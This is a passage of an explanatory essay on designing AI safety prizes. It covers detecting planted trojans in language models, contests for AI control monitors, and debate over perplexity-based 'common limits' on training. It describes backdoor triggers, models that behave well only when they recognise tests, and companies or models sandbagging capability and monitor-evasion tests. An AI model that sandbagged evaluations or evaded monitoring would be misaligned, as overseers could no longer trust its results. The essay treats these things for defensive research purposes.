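Repairs to AI systems are also less dependable than repairs to ordinary software. A programmer can often remove a bug by changing a few lines, but after KataGo's developer trained it against one attack, researchers soon found variations that still worked. For this reason, Rethink Priorities expected safety bounties to be less useful than bug bounties, and thought they would mainly help by showing which kinds of attack were common and by finding talented testers.

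### What it means when nobody finds a fault

A confirmed failure proves that a system can fail, but a lack of reports proves much less, because it also depends on how many people looked and how hard they tried. If a system has one serious fault and a skilled person has a 2% chance of finding it each week, ten people searching independently for twelve weeks have about a 9% chance of all missing it (0.98¹²⁰). Three people have about a 48% chance (0.98³⁶). Outsiders would see no reports in either case, and they rarely know how many people were searching.

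People looking for faults also tend to try similar things, so their failure to find any is even weaker evidence that none exist than this calculation implies. KataGo's users missed its weakness for about three years. Google's contest gave attackers unusually good access, and its 90-day rule would have been a demanding test by the standards of most contests, but a defence could have won because the small prizes for breaking it attracted few capable people.

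Planting faults is a partial remedy, because it measures how well the contestants search as well as how faulty the system is. In DARPA's final, the programs found 86% of the planted flaws. If they were equally good at finding real ones, the 18 they found would be out of about 21, and they would have missed about three. They probably missed more, because real flaws in well-used software have already escaped the people who maintain it, while the planted ones had to be findable for the contest to work.

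## How a safety prize could be designed

Before choosing the rules of a safety prize, a sponsor has to decide whether the problem suits one. Oscar Delaney, posting as OscarD, set out three conditions in July 2026. The winner should be hard to predict, because otherwise the sponsor could hire the obvious candidate. Judges should be able to check a solution easily. The sponsor should also want publicity and be able to get it, because fame attracts more effort than the money alone would. Public prizes are therefore a poor fit for sensitive work.

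### Hardware, interpretability and alignment

Delaney thinks the most promising prizes are for devices that verify how people use AI chips. If governments agreed to limit the training of new models, each would want proof that the others' data centres were only running existing models (*inference*). The AI Futures Project, which produced the "AI 2027" scenario, has argued for refitting data centres so that they can do only inference. A sponsor can specify what such a device must do and what it may cost, then test it. Nobody knows whether a chip maker, a security firm or a university group would build the best one.

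Only a device's ordinary functions would be cheap to test. The device would also have to withstand a government trying to get round it, and no fixed list of tests can cover everything a government might try. Publicity also has a drawback, because a published weakness would help anyone who wanted to cheat.

Parts of interpretability research also meet the conditions. In Jane Street's contest to find hidden triggers, the organisers had planted the triggers themselves, so contestants could not dispute the answers. Delaney worries that the field changes quickly. He cites the decline of sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many simpler features that people can try to interpret. Researchers recently had high hopes for them, and a prize for improving them might have looked irrelevant a year later. A sponsor can reduce this risk by paying for a result, such as finding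 a fault, and leaving the method open.

He places AI *control*, which aims to prevent harm even from a misaligned model, between hardware and alignment in how easily judges can check it. Contestants would build a supervisor from a weak model, with a fixed computing budget. The supervisor would have to flag a minimum share of the harmful actions taken by a stronger model that the organisers had made misaligned.

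Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it. He therefore considers an award of perhaps billions of dollars that a varied panel of safety researchers would pay once they agreed, with high certainty, that someone had solved alignment. He prefers smaller awards, though, because he expects progress to come in many steps. A billion dollars is about 19 days of OpenAI's research spending in 2025, so the large prize would matter much more to a university group than to the companies that build the strongest models. The panel would also have to rule out a model that behaves well only because it recognises tests, which nobody knows how to do.

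### Awards for work already done

A recognition prize avoids the problem of specifying the goal. Austin, a commenter on Delaney's post, suggested a "Nobel prize for ai safety", in which a trusted panel would pick the best technical, policy and organising work of each year. He thought prestige would be the main reward, and that the award would make safety work easier for outsiders to understand. Chris Leong replied that money can help create prestige. An annual award might also draw researchers in. Jin and colleagues found that topics grew faster after a scientific prize, though their study could not establish that the prize caused the growth.

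Judges who decide within a year may reward whatever is fashionable. Another comment, on Delaney's copy of the post, proposed a "Rolling Hindsight prize" for making things go well. Ten juries would judge each year's work, one in each of the next ten years, and each jury would award $10 million. Ten years of work would produce 100 awards totaling $1 billion, the last in year 20. A result that impressed people in 2028 but turned out not to matter would win early awards and miss the later ones. The commenter thought everything depended on picking the juries and getting them to describe what they would count as success. Without that description, researchers would have little to aim at, so the prize would do less to change what they work on.

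Austin also thought that people who like prizes overrate large awards and underrate recruitment, such as seeking out likely entrants, making it easy to enter and giving quick feedback. He considered a blog's book review contest very good at finding talented writers, but did not think highly of Open Philanthropy's high-paying essay prizes. This is one person's impression, but it agrees with the farm machinery evidence, where the number of awards affected entries but the size of the awards did not.

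### Choosing the rules

A sponsor can pay the first team to reach a goal or the best team on a fixed date. Challenge Works says that paying the first team favours speed, while paying the best entry favours quality and novelty but makes judging more complicated. A race gives teams a reason to stop improving once they can pass, as Stanford's team did when it left out its car's radar. A fixed date removes the need to rush, but a sponsor who must pay somebody every time can end up rewarding tricks, as the Loebner Prize did. Setting both a date and a minimum standard guards against both problems. Rigid rules leave no room for unexpected discoveries, but contestants may quit if the criteria keep changing, so changing the rules only between rounds seems a reasonable compromise.

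Staged awards help people who cannot afford to work for a year on the chance of winning. Suppose ten equally good teams compete for $1 million. With a single winner, each team can expect $100,000 on average, but nine of the ten get nothing. If the sponsor pays five finalists $100,000 each and gives the winner another $500,000, the average is the same and only five teams get nothing. Delaney suggests paying for partial results, and even for promising failures, if the teams share them, which also reduces duplicated work. For researchers with no savings, he would combine the prize with grants.

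Contestants can work out the answers to a hidden test by changing one answer at a time, resubmitting, and checking whether the score improves. They can then tailor their entries to the test, so organisers should report few scores. They should also keep separate cases for the final result, as the ARC Prize now does.

Even a well-kept hidden test covers only the failures its organisers thought of. Paying people to attack the entries guards against others, such as the ring attack on KataGo. The pay must be high enough to attract capable attackers, and the small sums in Google's planned contest might not have been. Paying for attacks also tempts contestants to leave a weakness in an entry on purpose and tell a friend where to look. The sponsor could remove most of that temptation by paying only for breaking entries that had already passed the hidden test, and by paying less for a break than the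 entry stood to win.

Some results do not last, including most of the failures that the Inverse Scaling Prize rewarded. A sponsor can guard against this by holding back part of the payment until the result holds up in later models. One proposal posted online would have AI companies share a prize of at least $10 million, paid only for techniques that stayed in a very advanced product for at least three months with no sign of misalignment. But the companies would be judging their own products, and three months is short compared with the years KataGo's users went without noticing its weakness.

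Delaney sees other advantages in paying later. By then, advanced AI may help with the judging, and a donor whose investments are growing fast could perhaps afford a prize more than twice as large. A commenter objected that this growth helps only if the donor expects a higher return than the contestant does. If everyone can double their money in a year, £1 million now is worth as much as £2 million in a year. Most researchers cannot invest as profitably as an early employee of an AI company, but they may be just as impatient for the money because they have rent to pay. Paying half at once and half later would suit them better.

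Contestants also have to trust that the sponsor will still have the money when the prize is due. Delaney recommends a reputable fund with a very low risk of bankruptcy. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments about the risks of AI. FTX went bankrupt two months later, which ended the contest.

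Compulsory publication guards against a winner keeping its method private, as MindsAI did in the 2024 ARC contest. Safety prizes need an exception to this rule because some entries will describe working attacks. The organisers could publish defences immediately and attacks only after companies have had time to respond.

An advance market commitment guards against a prototype that nobody makes or uses. For the data centre devices, a sponsor might promise to buy 10,000 units at $2,000 each, or $20 million in total, if they pass the tests. A manufacturer could then use the promise to raise money from investors. But buying the devices doesn't get them installed, and a data centre's owner has little reason to accept one unless a government requires it. The sponsor should therefore pay on installation, much as the vaccine sponsors paid only after poor countries had asked for the vaccine. This approach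 is harder to apply to alignment research, which has no comparable unit to buy.

### A prize for finding planted faults

A prize for programs that detect hidden faults in language models can combine these choices. The organisers plant trojans in some models, such as one that makes the model write insecure code whenever the user mentions a particular company, and leave others unmodified. Each contestant submits a program that must classify a model as faulty or clean within a fixed computing budget. The program does not receive the original model for comparison, since a real buyer might not have it.

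A sponsor with $5 million could divide it like this:

| Award | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ten qualifying awards | $1 million | Beat the organisers' own method after six months and publish the code |
| Attackers | $1 million | Plant faults that the qualifying programs miss |
| Main award | $1.5 million | Pass the hidden test after 18 months |
| Delayed award | $1.5 million | Pass again two years later, with the same program, on newer models |

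For the main award, the sponsor might want evidence that a program misses fewer than 1% of faults. As with the driverless cars, the sponsor needs enough independent faults that a program with a 1% miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all:

0.99²⁹⁸ = 0.05004  and  0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.04954.

So 299 hidden faults without a miss support a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

This test often fails programs that are better than the sponsor requires. A program that misses only 0.5% of faults, half the rate the sponsor allows, has a 22% chance of catching all 299, and one that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. If the organisers instead use 473 faults and allow one miss, passing is equally strong evidence of a miss rate below 1%, and the program that misses 0.1% has a 92% chance of passing. Better programs are then less likely to lose by bad luck, but the organisers have to prepare more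 models.

The test can also be too lenient when many teams enter. If 50 programs each miss 1% of faults and their results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes. If the programs that pass must then take a second test on another 299 faults, the chance that at least one passes both falls to about 12%.

The organisers must score false alarms as well, because a program that flags every model as faulty never misses a fault. The standard for false alarms may need to be much stricter than the one for misses. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a fault, and a program catches 99% of faults but raises an alarm for 1% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, it finds 99 of the 100 faulty ones and wrongly flags 999 clean ones. Only 9% of its alarms are real, and a company would soon ignore them. In a contest where half of the models were faulty, 99% of the same program's alarms would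 be real. To show a false alarm rate below 0.1%, the program would have to test 2,995 clean models without a false alarm.

Organisers cannot be sure that the models they label clean have no faults, though, as the odd behaviour of Jane Street's models showed. A detector might lose points for finding a real fault that the organisers didn't know about. Contestants should be able to appeal by showing an input that makes the model misbehave.

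The 1% figure applies only to faults like the ones in the test. If the organisers make 299 faults by varying 30 basic tricks, and a program either detects every version of a trick or misses them all, the test has only 30 independent cases. Detecting all 30 supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 10%.

Natural faults may differ in kind from planted ones. Organisers usually plant a fault with a short extra round of training, which can leave traces that a simple statistical method can detect. A natural fault develops throughout training along with everything else the model learns. It may have no exact trigger, only a tendency, such as agreeing too readily with users who sound upset. It may also be something nobody has thought of planting. Several teams using different methods could make the planted faults more varied, and the attackers' award pays for faults that existing programs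 miss. For the delayed award, organisers could also test the old programs on natural faults that people have found in real models since the contest. There would probably be too few of these to support a 1% claim, but even 20 would show whether success on planted faults carries over to natural ones.

### A public number as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested using a public number to hold capabilities back. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI companies compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss.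 If a model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

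A limit reverses the incentive of a prize, since a company gains by scoring badly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and write code, and this can improve it greatly without changing its loss. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability benchmarks:

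| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also argued that companies could easily evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong. The commenter Zach Stein-Perlman had made the same objection to Pachocki's post two weeks earlier. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, replied to him that perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, though he agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy. The post itself raised a problem that arises even without cheating, which is that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If one model gives a whole word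 a probability of one quarter, its loss on that word is 1.39. If another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, it predicts the word equally well, but its loss per token is 0.69. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was not hard, and counting loss per character on the same text would correct for it.

Kaplan's last objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The model of competing tasks predicts the same shift. With *k* = 0.5 and no prize, a company does 0.27 units each of pretraining and reinforcement learning. If a limit holds pretraining to 0.10, reinforcement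 learning rises to 0.35, which replaces half of what the limit removed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) repeats another of Anthropic's points, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that perplexity misses at least half the picture but found it highly useful. OpenAI's figures showed little change in pretraining over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a large improvement by GPT-6.2. Loss therefore seems to work better as a warning that pretraining is speeding up than as a limit on its own.

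Kaplan would add three measures: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These cover much of what loss leaves out, but his objection about gaming applies to them too. A company could train a model to do badly on the capability tests, or on the evasion tests, where a poor score looks reassuring. He also wants independent auditors inside the companies, where they could check how a model was trained as well as how it scored.
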